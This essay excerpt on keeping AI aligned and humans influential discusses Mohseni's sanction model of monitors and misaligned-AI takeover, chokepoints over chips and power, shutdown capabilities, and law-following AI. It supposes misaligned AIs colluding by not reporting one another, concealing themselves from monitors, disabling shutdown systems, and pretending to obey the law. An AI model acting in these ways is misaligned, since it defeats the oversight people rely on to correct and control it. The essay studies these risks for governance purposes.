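Mohseni's result that alignment lasts only under reliable penalties does not assume that AI needs repairs. Under this result, if misaligned AIs leave humans nothing, they take over unless monitors impose an expected loss on them at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give up.

Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of what they have to humans, while monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what each of those has. A misaligned AI's expected loss is then 25%, more than an aligned AI gives up, so misaligned AIs die out. If monitors caught fewer than a fifth of them, the expected loss would be below 10% and misaligned AIs would spread.

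Using AIs as monitors adds a tipping point, because misaligned AIs will not report one another, so detection falls as they spread. If aligned AIs do all the monitoring and would catch half of the misaligned ones when these are very rare, the tipping point comes when 60% of AIs are misaligned. Below that share misaligned AIs still die out, but above it they take over. If better concealment cut that detection rate from 50% to 30%, the tipping point would fall to about 33%.

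Human monitors would not have this problem, but they might find it harder to catch AIs much more capable than they are. One very caring AI could not make up for the rest. In a related result, Mohseni finds that if even one AI with resources cares too little, it keeps its resources and grows while the others give theirs away. The human share eventually falls to the pre-AI baseline or below.

Developers and customers can also act as monitors by retiring bad models or refusing to buy them, so the sanction condition is easier to meet today than it would be among AIs that ran their own supply chain.

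### Measuring dependence and keeping chokepoints

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as testing what AI can do. This is probably the cheapest of the proposals, since it would mainly require access to company records and a map of the supply chain like the one Cotra wants. Companies might resist because the information could reveal their plans to competitors.

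Measuring how much AI depends on people can help governments, workers and suppliers estimate how long their leverage might last, so that they can bargain before it disappears, but it doesn't give them leverage by itself. To be useful, the measurements would have to cover whether people can refuse to do the work as well as whether AI needs it.

Keeping chips and electricity under human control could make AI depend on people for longer. A government might require people to run some essential steps in a chip factory, or prevent AI companies from owning the power stations they use. These rules would also slow the shift of power to AI, which makes a peaceful bargain easier under Powell's condition. But they would make production slower and more expensive, and this disadvantage would grow as machines got better at the work reserved for people.

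Countries would also have to trust one another not to automate those steps secretly. A country that cheated could grow faster and then ignore the agreement, so rival governments would face a commitment problem of their own. Any leverage would belong only to whoever controlled the chokepoint.

A law that reserves work for humans also gives them less leverage than AI actually needing them. If AI could run a whole factory but the law required ten human operators, AI would lose little by driving them away. The operators would have leverage only while somebody could enforce the law. People would have more leverage if they controlled knowledge or equipment that AI could not reproduce, but only until it learned how. Reserving work that depends on such knowledge or equipment for humans can delay AI's independence, and the delay is valuable if people use it to improve alignment or enforcement.

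### Keeping the ability to do damage

Humans could also keep the ability to cut power to data centres, disable chips or destroy equipment. Mohseni identifies this as the only kind of leverage that could survive once AI no longer needed people. However, the threat would have to grow with AI's output, because the ability to destroy ten data centres would matter less as AI built thousands more.

Governments would probably control these systems, which would let them threaten rivals and their own citizens as well as AI. A mistaken or malicious shutdown could also cut off hospitals and food supplies that relied on AI. The AI would also have a reason to disable these systems, just as the United States had a reason to build an army after the Ohio alliance defeated it.

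A shutdown system would also be safer if it still worked after an AI attack than if people had to use it first. Fearon shows that a large advantage from attacking first can leave no peaceful agreement that both sides would keep. Suppose humans would have a 70% chance of winning if they struck first, but only 20% if the AI did. Peace is then stable only if the damage fighting would do to the two sides adds up to more than 50% of the value at stake. Otherwise, any split would leave at least one side expecting to do better by attacking first.

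This protection could outlast AI's need for people, but someone would have to keep expanding and defending it. If AI took over that job as well, the protection would depend on the AI's values.

### AI that obeys the law without being forced to

A different approach is to make the AI itself unwilling to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want designers to build AI agents that obey human laws. They consider agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes people commit with computers.

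An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously follows a defined set of human rules as if they applied to it as they would to a person. It would do so whether or not the person it worked for wanted it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe and colleagues build on the principle in agency law that employees are still responsible for obeying the law when they are told to break it. A law-following AI would refuse an order to forge an invoice, even if the forgery would benefit its owner.

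Setting terms early could be especially useful if the danger comes from AI's owners, because AI that had replaced soldiers and officials could still refuse to take part in a coup. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before giving AI agents government power, governments should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

Designers would have to settle many details. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) ask which country's laws an AI should follow if its developer, servers and users are in different places. They also ask how it should interpret unclear rules, how certain its compliance must be, and what should happen if it breaks the law. Legal ideas such as criminal intent may not fit machines well. Kolt and colleagues see obedience to law as a minimum standard that should accompany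 other kinds of alignment, and they don't want it to replace the regulation of AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise call their proposal only a first step.

AI companies and their customers would bear the immediate cost, since an agent that refused profitable illegal orders could lose business to one that didn't. So governments would probably have to require every company to build law-following agents. Kolt and colleagues say recent AI laws in California and New York come close to this idea, because the laws mention the risk of models doing things that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did them. But they still find too little institutional support for law-following agents.

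Law-following AI could in principle keep obeying the law after people lose their leverage over it, because it does not obey out of need or fear. Mohseni observes that any constraint inside an AI is a form of alignment. Obeying the law would be a narrower form than caring about people in general, and perhaps easier to specify, since the rules are already written down. But developers would still have to train it successfully and detect systems that only pretended to obey. If AIs that broke the law spread faster than those that obeyed it, monitors would have to protect the obedient ones, just as they would have to protect AIs that cared about people.

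An AI that obeys the law could also still harm humans if the law itself is bad. The law might let AI outbid humans for land, or it might contain a statute as unjust as the one Georgia used against the Cherokee. *Superintelligence and Law* calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence. Legislatures would have to change property and tax law while they could still decide what AI must obey.

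The people setting the terms would also have to decide how AI should treat later changes in the law. If it obeyed every new statute, whoever controlled the legislature could use AI against everyone else, and if AIs gained the vote, they could rewrite the rules themselves. If it followed only the laws in force when it was built, people could not correct mistakes in those laws. A constitution that protected certain human rights from ordinary legislation would be a compromise, but somebody would still have to interpret it, and if AI took over that job, it would determine how much protection those rights gave.
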